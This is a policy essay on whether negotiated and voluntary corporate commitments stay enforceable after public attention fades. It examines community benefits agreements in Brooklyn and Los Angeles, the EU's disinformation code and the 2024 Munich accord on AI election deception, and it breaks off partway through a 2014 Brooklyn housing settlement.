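# What keeps negotiated corporate commitments on technology enforceable after public attention fades

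## What these agreements are and what enforcing them takes

A negotiated commitment is a promise a company makes to another party in return for something, such as a building permit, the end of a lawsuit or political goodwill. Technology companies have made many of these promises. Microsoft made them to the US government over Windows, Facebook to a US regulator over its users' privacy, and the developers of the most capable AI models to several governments over safety. The company usually gets its benefit early but has to keep its promise for years. During that time, the officials who negotiated the deal may leave office and reporters may move on to other stories.

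The problem is easiest to see in a property deal, because anyone can count apartments. On June 27, 2005, the developer Bruce Ratner and New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, announced at a Brooklyn press conference that Ratner's company had reached an agreement with eight community groups over Atlantic Yards, a planned basketball arena and cluster of towers. A reporter asked how anyone would enforce a document with no government behind it. "It's legally binding," Ratner answered, according to The Brooklyn Paper's *In Bruce We Trust*, and he mentioned penalties, mediation and lawsuits. Bloomberg interrupted with what he considered more important: "you have Bruce Ratner's word." He then signed the agreement in front of the cameras, but only as a witness. The Brooklyn Paper noted that the agreement put no duty on any city body and that the groups would have to pay for any lawsuit themselves.

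The district's state senator, Velmanette Montgomery, told Our Time Press that the benefits were "10 years out". Twenty years later, developers had not started 877 of the project's 2,250 promised affordable apartments, and the state agency entitled to charge them for the delay was putting off collection, as the neighborhood coalition BrooklynSpeaks (2025) complained. The project was still unfinished in June 2026, when the agency pitched a new $5 billion plan to complete it (Miller, 2026, *ESD pitches $5B plan to complete Pacific Park*).

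Ratner was right that the groups could go to court, but the apartments were still missing. A legal right to enforce a promise is only one of several things that enforcement requires.

### Four kinds of agreement

| Agreement | Parties | What each side gives | Who hears a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community benefits agreement (CBA) | A developer and community groups | Jobs, affordable homes or money, for support or silence | A civil court, if a signatory sues |
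| Consent decree | A company and whoever sued it, often a government | Changed conduct, for the end of the case | The court that entered the decree |
| Monitored settlement | A company and a prosecutor or regulator | Reforms under an outside monitor, for a dropped, delayed or reduced case | The prosecutor or regulator, then usually a court |
| Voluntary pledge | A company and the public or a government | A stated aim, for goodwill | Usually nobody |

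The categories overlap somewhat (a consent decree can also come with a monitor), but they differ a good deal in who can respond to a breach and what they can do.

Community groups have leverage in a CBA because they can slow down or block the approvals a developer needs (Been 2010, *Community Benefits Agreements*). But a court will treat a promise as binding only if each party gives something of value, called *consideration*, and some lawyers doubt that community groups give any. William Valletta, a former general counsel of New York's planning department, remarked that they presumably "can't sell their vote on their participation in democracy". Salkin and Lavine quote that objection in *Understanding Community Benefits Agreements* (2008), but think a promise not to oppose a project would probably be enough, since courts do not generally ask whether consideration was adequate. They think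 a promise not to sue would more clearly qualify. No court had settled the question when they wrote.

*Standing* is the right to bring a particular claim before a court. Contract law generally gives it only to those who signed, and coalitions dissolve, so advisers tell each group in a coalition to sign in its own name. The exception is a *third-party beneficiary*, a person outside the contract who may enforce it because the parties made it directly and primarily for that person's benefit. In 1990, an Oregon appeals court let members of a homeowners' association sue on this basis after a subdivider broke an agreement with the county to improve roads. The parties to the Atlantic Yards agreement ruled this out by writing that only they and their permitted successors would gain any rights, so a family waiting for one of the apartments could not sue under it.

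A city can gain the power to enforce a community benefits agreement (CBA) by writing it into a development agreement, the city's own contract with the developer. Salkin and Lavine found that only about a dozen states authorized development agreements. In other states, the community groups that sign a CBA mostly have to enforce it themselves.

A consent decree also begins as a settlement, but the court enters it as its own order. In *Kindred v. Duckworth*, a federal appeals court repeated the Supreme Court's 1992 description of a consent decree as partly a contract, but one that the parties expect a court to enforce like any other judgment. A company that breaks the decree therefore risks *contempt*, the offense of disobeying a court, and a judge can fine it until it complies. Much depends on the trial judge, because the appeals court said it would overturn a contempt ruling only if that judge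 had clearly erred or abused their discretion.

A decree often gives the people it is meant to help no right to enforce it. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Prudential Securities Incorporated*, former investors who had won awards through a decree's claims process tried to enforce the decree on behalf of a wider class, arguing that Prudential's opening offers had been improperly low. The courts rejected the attempt because the parties had written the decree so as not to give outsiders standing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency that also polices privacy promises, took the same position on its own consent orders in a court filing. It said private parties may not enforce them, so an injured user cannot enforce an order if the agency loses interest.

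Monitored settlements often arise from criminal cases. Under *deferred prosecution*, prosecutors hold back a charge while the company reforms, and drop it if the company does. They may also require the company to hire an independent monitor, a practice the Government Accountability Office described to Congress in *Corporate Crime* (2009). A company that breaks the deal faces the original charge only if the prosecutor decides to bring it.

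A voluntary pledge has none of these means of enforcement. In 2007 the British grocer Tesco was planning hundreds of stores in California and neighboring states, and a coalition demanded a CBA. Tesco refused, pointing to its pledge to open shops in underserved areas. According to Salkin and Lavine, it asked the public for a relationship based on its deeds. If Tesco had then opened no such shops, the coalition would have had no contract to enforce, because nobody had given Tesco anything in return for the pledge. A regulator can sometimes punish a false public statement as deception, but such a case concerns the statement and seldom ends in an order to carry out the plan. Salkin and Lavine concluded that a CBA may not work when the developer does not believe it needs one.

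### The chain of enforcement

A promise holds years later only if six things are in place at once: a duty precise enough to breach, someone who can see the breach, an enforcer entitled to act, a reason for that enforcer to act, a consequence worse than complying, and an obligation that ends only when the company has done what it promised. Each depends on the others, so a precise duty is worth little if nobody is watching for breaches or if the person watching has nobody to report them to.

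Much of the weakness in these agreements comes from vague wording accepted early on, while everybody is still pleased. In the Atlantic Yards agreement, Been found, the developers promised to "work towards" a high school, to "seek to" do various things, and to provide space for a health center at a rent and on terms that the parties would agree later. It is hard to say what would count as breaking such promises. Columbia University's 2007 memorandum on its expansion into West Harlem set a firm total of $150 million but left $76 million of it for community programs that nobody had yet chosen. By contrast, anyone could check whether a developer had finished a stated number of apartments by a stated month.

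Most duties are harder to observe than buildings. Both sides have a record of a single payment, but the evidence that a company has kept a promise about wages or local hiring is in its own payroll and personnel files. Been notes that community groups often distrust the developer's reports and then have to pay for independent checks. One remedy is to have the developer pay for the monitoring, as Ratner's company agreed to do in Brooklyn. But a developer that pays the monitor may also influence it, and Salkin and Lavine warn of a conflict of interest where nobody has secured the monitor's independence.

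A coalition's ability to enforce an agreement can also weaken over time. Groups that came together to negotiate may not have the energy to police the agreement, and neighborhoods change. If the developer sells the site and the buyer never signed the agreement, the groups may have trouble holding the buyer to it. Handing enforcement to a city solves some of these problems but makes the groups depend on city officials. When the only contract is between the city and the developer, the groups may see a breach that officials will not take to court.

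Groups that have the right to enforce an agreement may not want to use it. Once the developer has its permits, the groups have already given up what they had to trade, and enforcement takes money and goodwill. A newer Brooklyn case, separate from Atlantic Yards, shows how inaction can seem reasonable to the people involved. In 2022 the developers of two projects on Atlantic Avenue committed to making 35 percent of the apartments affordable, but the buildings have 25 percent. After interest rates rose sharply, the owner cited cost pressures, and nonprofit partners whom the local council member had recruited agreed to renegotiate, according to City Limits' *How a 35% Affordable Housing Pledge in Brooklyn Was Torpedoed* (2026).

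Engquist (2026) defends the outcome in *Bait and switch?*, arguing that the original deal had become unviable and that the developer donated another lot for 46 affordable apartments, which brings the affordable share across the three sites to 35 percent. That is a fair point about this deal, since strict enforcement might have produced no apartments. Allowing such changes is more worrying as a general practice, because other developers can see that a 35 percent promise is open to revision after the rezoning and will take that into account when they make their own promises.

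Public enforcers' willingness to impose monitors also changes over time. The US Department of Justice wrote in a 2023 memo that monitors can be an "effective means of reducing the risk of recurrence" of corporate misconduct. Its Fraud Section imposed five monitorships in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024, and one in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Building trust from day one*. In May 2025 the head of the Criminal Division replaced the 2023 policy with new standards for imposing and overseeing monitors (Galeotti, *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, 2025). Some existing monitorships then ended early (Compliance Week, *Assessing the impact of the DOJ's monitorship policy six months in*, 2025).

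Those early endings bear on the last link in the chain, the *release condition*, which is what must be true before a duty or its supervision stops. It can be a date or proof that the work is done. A company may be able to wait out a fixed date, but if it must prove completion, delay prolongs its supervision. Requiring proof is stronger on paper, although it still needs someone who will refuse to sign off on unfinished work.

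### The deterrence condition

The middle of this chain fits into a short piece of arithmetic, the standard one in the economics of law enforcement. Let C be the cost of compliance, p the chance that someone sees a breach, q the chance that the enforcer acts once someone has seen it, and L the company's loss if the enforcer does act. The company gains by complying when

C < p × q × L

In a hypothetical case, keeping a promise costs a company $8 million. While the deal is in the news, the chance that someone spots a breach is 0.8, the chance that the enforcer then acts is 0.5, and the resulting loss would be $50 million. The expected loss from a breach is 0.8 × 0.5 × $50 million, or $20 million, so the company complies. Some years later, each of the three figures has halved. The expected loss is now 0.4 × 0.25 × $25 million, or $2.5 million, and breaking the promise saves the company $5.5 million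 on average. Because the three figures are multiplied together, halving each one removes seven-eighths of the deterrent.

Press coverage can plausibly raise p, q and L. It raises p because reporters look for breaches and insiders know whom to call. It raises q because an official who may have to explain on camera why nothing happened has a reason to act. It raises L because a company found in breach publicly can also lose customers, recruits or its next permit, on top of any fine. These effects may end when the coverage does.

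The same example illustrates why a single safeguard may not be enough. If a monitor keeps p at 0.8 while the other factors decline, the expected loss is $5 million, still below the $8 million cost of compliance. If the enforcer also remains as willing to act as it was at the start, the expected loss is $10 million, and complying is again the cheaper choice.

With p at 0.4 and q at 0.25, the loss L would have to exceed $80 million to protect an $8 million duty. The natural way to raise L in a private contract is through *liquidated damages*, a sum that the parties fix in advance and that the company owes if it misses a stated duty. But courts enforce such a clause only if the sum is a reasonable forecast of the provable injury, and otherwise strike it down as a penalty, as the legal scholars Charles Goetz and Robert Scott explain. The parties cannot inflate the sum merely because breaches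 are hard to catch. If they set it too low, the company may find it cheaper to pay than to perform the duty. Ratner's company could leave its obligation to run a pre-apprentice training program by paying the community coalition $500,000 once, which was the cheaper choice if the program was going to cost more than that.

An order to do what the company already promised may deter even less. If the worst outcome is performing late, L roughly equals C, and p × q × C is smaller than C unless detection and enforcement are both certain. Contempt fines help because the company must pay them and still perform the original duty.

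This model crudely treats a company as a single calculating decision-maker, when plenty of promises survive because an employee believes in them or a cautious lawyer insists. It also holds C fixed, but the Atlantic Avenue developers complained that C had jumped. Still, the model shows why activity in the first year proves little, since p, q and L are all high then. The better test is whether anyone still checked after coverage fell, whether the enforcer acted on what it learned, and whether the company delivered or let the promise lapse without saying so, as happened with many corporate climate targets for 2020.

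Hardly anyone has measured press coverage of each agreement year by year. Researchers usually guess when attention faded from how much time has passed, which makes it hard to separate the effect of lost attention from the effects of a new administration or a bad market. Attention can also return. City Limits published its account of the Atlantic Avenue pledge four years after the developers made it, but by then the partners had already agreed to renegotiate.

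## Voluntary pledges: climate targets for 2020 and the technology industry's codes

A company that misses a target it set for itself hasn't broken a contract, so any penalty has to come from customers, investors or the press. The corporate climate targets that expired in 2020 are a good test of whether such penalties occur, because each had a number and a deadline. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Nature Climate Change, January 2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu traced 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020.

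### What happened to the 2020 climate targets

The researchers used annual questionnaires in which companies report their own emissions to CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project. They kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered over 80 percent of a company's direct emissions or of its emissions from purchased energy. The average target was a cut of about 24 percent.

A target counted as achieved if the company's last report on it showed 100 percent progress or marked it as achieved. It counted as failed if the company still reported on it in the 2021 questionnaire, which covered 2020, but had fallen short. It counted as disappeared if the company stopped reporting on it before 2021 without having reached it. For example, a firm might announce a 2020 target in 2016, give progress figures for two years and leave the target out from 2019 on. Jiang and colleagues excluded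 companies that had stopped answering CDP altogether, so the firms whose targets disappeared were still filling in the questionnaire.

| Outcome | Firms | Firms that issued a press release on the outcome | Firms whose outcome the media covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 (60.8%) | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 (8.5%) | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 (30.7%) | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 88 probably understates how many firms missed their targets. Among firms that dropped a target for cutting total emissions, the researchers calculated from disclosed emissions that 63.2 percent would have missed it. Some of the others had replaced the 2020 target with a more ambitious later one, so dropping a target was not always an evasion. The pandemic explains few of the dropped targets, since only 15 percent of the firms that dropped theirs did so in 2020.

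Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that missed their targets. Only 26 of these firms acknowledged the miss in their reports, and only 16 used a word like "failed" or "missed".

They then tested whether the failed firms were penalized. Share prices and trading volumes did not move significantly in the days around the news. Compared with firms that had met their targets, the failed firms also saw no significant worsening in media sentiment or in their scores from environmental rating agencies, and no significant rise in shareholder proposals. With 88 failed firms, the tests could have missed a small penalty. But long-term media sentiment and the environmental scores from two rating agencies, MSCI and Asset4, had all improved significantly when companies announced their 2020 targets, although share prices did not react then either. The media covered the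 announcements of 89 firms and the outcomes of 51.

The three firms whose missed targets the media covered were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. Around the time of the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8 percent worse than expected and FedEx's 4.2 percent worse, and both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two share prices are weak evidence, since other news could have moved them. It seems more telling that all three companies had already admitted the failure in their own reports. Companies largely controlled whether their failures were detected, and those that stayed quiet fared better than those that disclosed them.

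Outside pressure may still help. Firms that got more press coverage on emissions met their targets more often, as did firms in countries with a freer press. But mandatory environmental disclosure was associated with lower achievement, because more targets disappeared in the countries that required it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that missing a target may do a firm more harm in those countries, which gives it more reason to drop the target. They also allow that firms elsewhere may be reporting successes of poorer quality.

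These targets are only a baseline for negotiated promises, which differ in two ways that have opposite effects on whether companies keep them. First, nobody had given the companies anything in return for the targets, so nobody had a bargain to protect or a particular reason to remember them. A regulator or a neighborhood coalition that has made concessions should be harder to ignore. Second, the companies chose their own targets, and some presumably chose what they were going to do anyway. Someone who bargains for a promise usually wants the company to do more than that, which makes the promise more expensive to keep. The 61 percent who reported success therefore don't show how often companies keep promises that others extracted from them.

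### The EU's disinformation code, 2018 to 2022

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation did have another party, the European Commission, the EU's executive. In 2018 the Commission convened a forum in which the large platforms and advertising associations drafted the text, with advice from a "Sounding Board" of media, academic and civil society representatives. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed that October, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later. The signatories got goodwill and a large say in their own obligations.

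The text had 15 commitments, such as labeling political advertising, closing fake accounts and helping researchers. Each signatory chose which commitments applied to it and reported once a year on its own performance, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020). The signatories also promised to pick an independent organization to review those reports. Before anyone had signed, the Sounding Board objected that the draft had "no clear and meaningful commitments" and "no compliance or enforcement tool".

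The code nevertheless produced results while it was under scrutiny. The Commission monitored the platforms closely before the European Parliament elections of May 2019, and the platforms introduced the EU's first labels and searchable public libraries for political advertisements. Between March and September 2019, Facebook ran about 444,000 political ads in the EU under this system, worth about €31.5 million.

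The signatories did worse at submitting to outside review. The European Court of Auditors, which checks how EU institutions perform, found that they had not carried out the annual review they had agreed to. They had no common representative and could not agree on who would conduct it. The numbers they reported were also hard to use. Google said it had blocked or removed more than 82.5 million advertisements related to COVID-19 in eight months of 2020, while Twitter said it had found no promoted tweets containing misinformation. The two companies may have been counting different things, and the Commission could not verify either figure. The auditors concluded that nobody was holding the platforms accountable.

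In 2022 the signatories agreed to a much more detailed code, with 44 commitments broken down into 128 measures and specified questions to answer and figures to supply. Large platforms had to report every six months on a shared public website. The signatories and the Commission also set up a permanent task force, which the Commission chairs. They intended the code to become a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. Under that law the Commission can fine the largest services up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover.

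More detailed questions at least made it easier to see what was missing. Nine academics reviewed the first reports from Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter. They judged that 55 percent of the answers to qualitative questions and 64 percent of the answers to quantitative ones were missing or inadequate, according to The Journal, an Irish news site.

Twitter left the code in May 2023, under its new owner, Elon Musk. It could leave because the code was voluntary, but it was still bound by the DSA. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million over its advertising transparency and misleading verification badges, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in KPMG's journal *Compact*. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved X's plan for complying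 in July 2026. X was fined for breaking the law but faced no financial penalty for abandoning its promises on disinformation.

The companies that stayed had a mixed record. Botan and Meyer (2025), in *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, assessed Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok on eight commitments for the first half of 2024. Two reviewers per service scored how complete and verifiable the company's reports were, and checked them against outside sources. Of the 32 grades, 4 were "high", 16 "partial" and 12 "low". Microsoft was graded "low" on all eight commitments, although Botan and Meyer note that its services may carry less risk.

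They also surveyed 91 experts on whether the companies' efforts did any good, and the answers did not match the grades. TikTok scored "high" for its documentation of researchers' access to data, yet the experts rated its support for research "poor". They rated Meta's "excellent", although its reports on the same subject received only partial or low grades. A monitor who relies mainly on company reports can end up grading how well companies document their efforts rather than how well those efforts work.

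### What happened when the code became auditable

In January 2025 the signatories asked the Commission to convert the code into a code of conduct under the DSA. The Commission and the board of national regulators agreed that February, with effect from July 1. The wording hardly changed, according to the website of the renamed Code of Conduct on Disinformation, but independent auditors would now check every year whether a platform was keeping the commitments it had accepted. After a negative finding, the platform would have a month to deal with the auditors' recommendations and report back to the Commission. Full adherence could also count in a platform's favor when the Commission judged whether it was doing enough about the risks its service creates, as the DSA requires of the largest platforms.

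Signatories could still choose which measures to accept, and the new lists they filed with their request were shorter. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compares them with the lists from 2022. Across eleven services, accepted measures fell from 845 to 581, or by 31 percent. Measures on fact-checking fell by 64 percent, and those on political advertising and on support for researchers by more than half. Microsoft's three services each gave up at least half of their measures. Every platform withdrew from a commitment to fund and work with an independent body that would vet researchers for access to sensitive data.

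Google's withdrawal is the most striking. For the first half of 2024, Botan and Meyer gave it the only "high" grades for working with fact-checkers and using their findings. By January 2025 it had dropped every fact-checking measure as not "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable". The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) also thought Google's earlier work with fact-checkers was promising, except at YouTube. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) found that YouTube had made no effort to integrate fact-checking. It also complained that some platforms which had ignored their commitments for years were now abandoning them while still presenting themselves as signatories.

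LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, said that fact-checking measures were out of proportion to its risks, though its own 2024 risk assessment had rated the risk of election misinformation "high". LinkedIn also cited "auditing challenges" and objected that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague. The Sounding Board had made a similar complaint in 2018, but LinkedIn was using it to explain why it would not sign. Democracy Reporting International found LinkedIn's argument unconvincing, because the code attaches fairly simple measures to each commitment, such as how many times users saw a media literacy tool.

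Google, Microsoft and TikTok had a better excuse for dropping the measures on political advertising, since they no longer accept political ads. Democracy Reporting International replies that a ban also needs enforcing, and that political actors had recently got around TikTok's ban during elections in Romania. Meta kept most of its fact-checking measures but said it would keep reviewing whether they applied. TikTok kept some of its own on condition that similar services did the same, so it could drop them if Meta withdrew.

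The deterrence condition, C < p × q × L, assumes that the duty is fixed, but here signatories could withdraw. A signatory can comply at cost C, break the promise at an expected cost of p × q × L, or withdraw at some cost E. It keeps the promise only if C is smaller than both p × q × L and E. Audits raise p, and the DSA gives the Commission stronger reasons and means to act, but neither helps much if a company can first withdraw at little cost. The DSA does place some burden on withdrawal, because a platform that declines a measure is supposed to show that it deals with the risk equally well in some other way. The platforms evidently did not find this burden very heavy in January 2025.

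It is not yet clear whether the audits will make the remaining promises firmer. The platforms published their first reports under the converted code in March 2026, and the disinformation commitments entered the annual audits only in the 2025–26 cycle. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that some documents from that audit cycle were still unpublished on December 1, 2026. It also describes a case from another part of the DSA, which suggests that an auditor can expose a breach but the Commission has to act on it. For the second year running, auditors found the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors, and Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors.

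Platforms also choose their auditors. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) points out that X replaced its auditor after a critical first report, though 17 of the 19 services with two rounds of audits kept theirs.

### The Munich accord on AI in elections

On February 16, 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies promised to take "reasonable precautions" against AI-generated deception in that year's elections. The signatories, eventually 27, included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. Voters in New Hampshire had just received robocalls in a fake version of Joe Biden's voice, which gave the companies good reason to act in public. The accord's eight commitments included detecting deceptive content, educating voters and being open about what the companies were doing. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute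 at New York University, welcomed the promises at the time but called them "entirely unenforceable" and noted that there was no agreed way to measure progress.

A year later the Brennan Center tried to measure progress anyway. Its report *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) draws on three opportunities signatories had to report what they had done. In May 2024 Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them. In September the accord's website published progress updates from those who chose to send one. In December the Brennan Center emailed all 27 to ask what specific actions they had taken on each numbered commitment and, where it applied, on the White House AI commitments of 2023.

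Warner got information from 85 percent of the companies. Fewer than half sent an update to the accord's website, and 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Who was asking probably mattered more than fading attention. A senator can call hearings and write laws, while a research institute can only publish a report. The US election was over by December, which may have reduced attention, but the response was already poor in September, before the election.

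The quality of the answers may also have depended on who asked. In its update for the accord's website, Google said in general terms that it supported media literacy efforts, and the reviewers rated its commitment to public education partly met. Google told Warner about election information panels and €25 million in funding, and the reviewers rated the same commitment met. Other replies were vaguer. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation. Amazon's reply to the Brennan Center (Schrantz, 2025) covers security certificates, testing and watermarks for AI-generated images, but does not mention elections.

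The companies that reported addressed about two-thirds of the commitments on average. That figure reflects only what they chose to report, and the reviewers accepted every claim as true because the accord gave outsiders no right to audit and set no common measures. A "not met" rating does not prove that a company did nothing, because in 65.5 percent of such ratings the company had filed no report. The Brennan Center could therefore show which companies had reported, and how fully, but not which had kept their commitments. It also found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of a major election in 2024, but nobody can say how much credit the accord deserves for that.

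### Speed, flexibility and a first draft of the law

Defenders of voluntary codes say that they are quick to agree, easy to adapt, and useful as drafts for later legislation. They are right about speed. Platforms in the EU had public libraries of political ads in place for the 2019 elections, while the EU's regulation on political advertising took effect only in October 2025. (Google responded to the regulation by no longer accepting political ads in the EU.) The Munich signatories agreed on a text within weeks of the Biden robocalls. No legislature could have acted that quickly, and a code that works for one election is useful even if it later weakens.

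Flexibility also had benefits. When the pandemic began, the Commission could ask the platforms to promote reliable health information and report on it, without waiting for a new law. WhatsApp and Messenger accepted measures against misinformation even though, as messaging services, they fall largely outside the DSA. But companies could also decide to reduce their commitments, and after taking on extra duties in 2020, they dropped hundreds of measures in 2025.

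The argument about later law is the most interesting one because Europe did use the voluntary code as a draft. The 2022 text passed into the DSA system almost unchanged, and it is more specific than much of the law around it. For a time, the platforms' reports under the code were the only source of figures on how many researchers had applied for data under the DSA and how many were rejected. The fact-checkers' network still considers the code fit for purpose. But the companies had agreed to much of it when agreeing had few consequences. Legislators who treat a voluntary code as evidence of what the industry will accept may find that companies accepted its terms only while they were voluntary.

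The EU code has at least lasted. In October 2026, eight years after the first companies signed, the climate information group QuotaClimat joined at the Commission's invitation (Torrente, 2026, *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*). One likely reason the code has lasted is that the Commission has staff whose job is to keep asking for reports, whether or not an election is coming. The Munich accord had only a convener, the security conference, which held a discussion in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024 and a roundtable in February 2025.

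## Community benefits agreements in Los Angeles and Brooklyn

Unlike the voluntary pledges, a community benefits agreement (CBA) gives a party a contractual right to sue. Coalitions in Los Angeles and Brooklyn each signed a CBA for land around a sports arena more than twenty years ago, so enough time has passed to see whether anyone used that right.

### Los Angeles, 2001

In May 2000, the owners of the Staples Center, an arena that had opened in downtown Los Angeles the year before, announced plans to surround it with hotels, shops, offices and apartments. The site was among some of the city's poorest neighborhoods. Community organizers and labor unions formed a coalition that grew to include 29 organizations and about 300 local residents, and it made a deal with the developer, the Anschutz Entertainment Group (AEG). Marantz (2015), in *What Do Community Benefits Agreements Deliver?*, used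 public records and thirty interviews to find out what became of that deal.

The coalition could threaten to sue under the California Environmental Quality Act, which lets private groups challenge a government in court for approving a project without properly studying its effects. Such a suit might have delayed construction. The unions gave the coalition political influence but also limited how far it would go. The president of the hotel workers' union was wary of anything that might slow the project, because the project was likely to create many permanent union jobs.

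The coalition wanted to enforce the deal itself because it did not trust the city to do so. An evaluation for the city council had called the city's approach to its 1997 living wage law "remarkably passive". The coalition and AEG therefore signed a separate contract, the Cooperation Agreement, which let the groups sue AEG over the CBA without any action by the city. In return, the groups promised to testify for the project at public hearings and gave up certain legal claims, including some under the environmental law. Three months later, the city council approved the project and wrote the CBA into its own development agreement with AEG.

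The coalition could sue if the developer failed to follow the agreement's procedures on jobs, but not if it missed the agreement's goals. Those goals were for at least 70 percent of permanent jobs to pay a living wage, and for half of the jobs available in any six months to go to targeted applicants, such as low-income people living within three miles. The developer was required to report on wages every year, consult the coalition about prospective tenants, obey the living wage law and pay up to $100,000 for a nonprofit to run the hiring program. The nonprofit would then report on hiring.

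The promises on housing and parks were firmer. Developers of apartments in the district had to build or subsidize one affordable home for every five homes there, and AEG had to lend affordable housing developers $650,000 without interest. It also had to give $1 million for nearby parks and recreation, with five years to complete the work after a study of local needs.

### What the Los Angeles agreement delivered

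AEG filed no wage report until 2014, thirteen years after it signed the agreement. It filed that report the day Marantz emailed its lawyer to ask for it, and he thinks his research may have been the reason. According to the report, the district had reached the 70 percent target by 2013, but there were no figures for earlier years.

Marantz repeatedly asked the nonprofit for the hiring reports but never got them, and neither the city clerk nor AEG had any record of them. Two other researchers had written that AEG met its hiring goals, but Marantz points out that they gave no project-wide evidence for any six-month period. Nobody can now say how many of the jobs went to the people the program was for.

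The wage result may owe little to the agreement either. The city's living wage law probably covered many of the employers anyway, and the CBA counted any job under a union contract as a living wage job, whatever it paid. The tenants also included a law firm and a broadcast network, which would presumably have paid well without the agreement.

The developers contributed to the required number of affordable homes but paid little toward them. The CBA required them to "develop or cause to be developed" these homes, and nobody had defined what causing involved. At first the city's development agreement made up for this by withholding permits for more than 250 market-rate apartments until at least 40 affordable ones existed. Then AEG sold some of the land and asked the city to clarify what it and the buyers owed. The revised agreement of 2005 capped their future contributions at $40,000 per required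 home, with no adjustment for inflation. Coalition members replied that this would not cover the cost of a home, but the CBA's vague wording gave them little basis to sue. Marantz estimates that the developers contributed about $13.2 million in all, roughly a tenth of what it cost to build the 366 homes in the five projects they supported.

The coalition's legal claim had some value in one dispute. Figueroa South Land, a developer that had bought into the district, wanted its subsidy for 200 dormitory units for young people in a job-training program to count toward the housing obligation, although the CBA gave priority to housing suitable for families. After a coalition lawyer objected, the coalition agreed not to press its case, and AEG and Figueroa South Land's parent company each paid $200,000 to a community land trust associated with the coalition. The payments were a real concession,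 but the dormitory still supplied 200 of the 377 homes that could count toward the obligation.

Other rules already required much of what the coalition won. All the housing projects except the dormitory received federal Low Income Housing Tax Credits, which came with stricter income limits than the CBA's. The developer of Metropolitan Lofts, a 264-unit building one block away with no CBA, still had to reserve at least 20 percent of the apartments for tenants earning no more than half the area's median income. The agreement may have led to larger apartments, since some of the projects it supported had three- and four-bedroom units and Metropolitan Lofts had none.

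AEG paid the full $1 million for parks and recreation, half toward a city park and half toward a recreation center. The park improvements were ready on time, but the center opened in October 2013, almost six years late. The money may also have replaced other park spending, because AEG could ask for credit against the park fees that the city charges developers, and the coalition had promised to support the request. One of the coalition's lawyers told Marantz that the coalition preferred money it could control to fees that disappeared into a city account.

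Conditions in Los Angeles favored enforcement. The coalition had experienced negotiators and lawyers, and its agreement had the features that advocates of CBAs recommend, including public reports. Even so, Marantz found no evidence that the coalition ever used its power to enforce the living wage law, and the wage reports were missing for over a decade. He suggests that administering the hiring program may have been too much work for the coalition. The agreement was also arguably the first CBA in the country, so later coalitions could learn from its mistakes.

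### Brooklyn's missing monitor

The eight groups that signed the Atlantic Yards agreement in Brooklyn in 2005 were in a weaker position than those in Los Angeles. Norman Oder (2006), a journalist who writes a watchdog blog about the project, reported that only a few had any track record in the fields they were supposed to work in. At least some were taking money from the developer, Forest City Ratner, and according to Oder (2012), the company eventually funded all eight in some way. In Los Angeles, the practice was for signatories to accept no money from developers. The payments to the land trust there came later, to settle a dispute.

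The main safeguard was an independent compliance monitor. The company was to pay for the monitor through an escrow fund, The Brooklyn Paper reported at the time, and appoint one "as soon as reasonably practicable". In October 2005 a company executive said a committee was finalizing a request for proposals, according to WNYC's *As Barclays Opens, Neighbors Still Grumble*. The next year Bertha Lewis of ACORN, one of the signatories, defended the agreement's credibility by pointing to the monitor. A request for proposals came out in 2007, but the company hired nobody. Asked about it in 2010, an executive claimed that the agreement had taken effect only when construction of the arena began that March, City Limits reported. The arena opened in September 2012 without a monitor, and City Limits later confirmed that there never was one.

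The lack of a monitor was an easy breach to see. But only the eight signatories could sue over it, and the company they would have sued funded them. Oder (2011) noted that none of them had tried to enforce the clause. According to Oder (2016), the state agency in charge of the project considered the agreement outside its purview. So the agreement's other promises, such as a goal that 35 percent of construction jobs go to minority workers, went without the independent check that its supporters had advertised.

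The project did deliver some of the benefits. Greenland, a Shanghai-based company that later took over most of it, gave City Limits a list of them that included more than 1,300 affordable apartments, a health center and a school.

### The penalty nobody collected

A different coalition, BrooklynSpeaks, obtained a much stronger promise in 2014. The state had given the developer until 2035 to finish the affordable apartments, and the coalition was preparing to sue under federal fair-housing law. Residents of four nearby districts were expected to get preference for half of the apartments. The coalition argued that many Black residents would lose this preference if the apartments came decades late, because rising rents would already have driven them out of those districts.

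The threat was well timed, because Forest City Ratner was trying to sell 70 percent of the remaining project to Greenland. Oder (2014) explains in *Looking at the agreement for affordable housing and public oversight* that a settlement removed the lawsuit and let the sale go ahead. The state agency, Empire State Development, promised the coalition that it would require all 2,250 affordable apartments by May 2025 and charge the developer $2,000 a month for each one missing. The city promised to spend that money on affordable housing in the same four districts. In exchange, the coalition signed a covenant not to sue, giving up the claims it had at the time.

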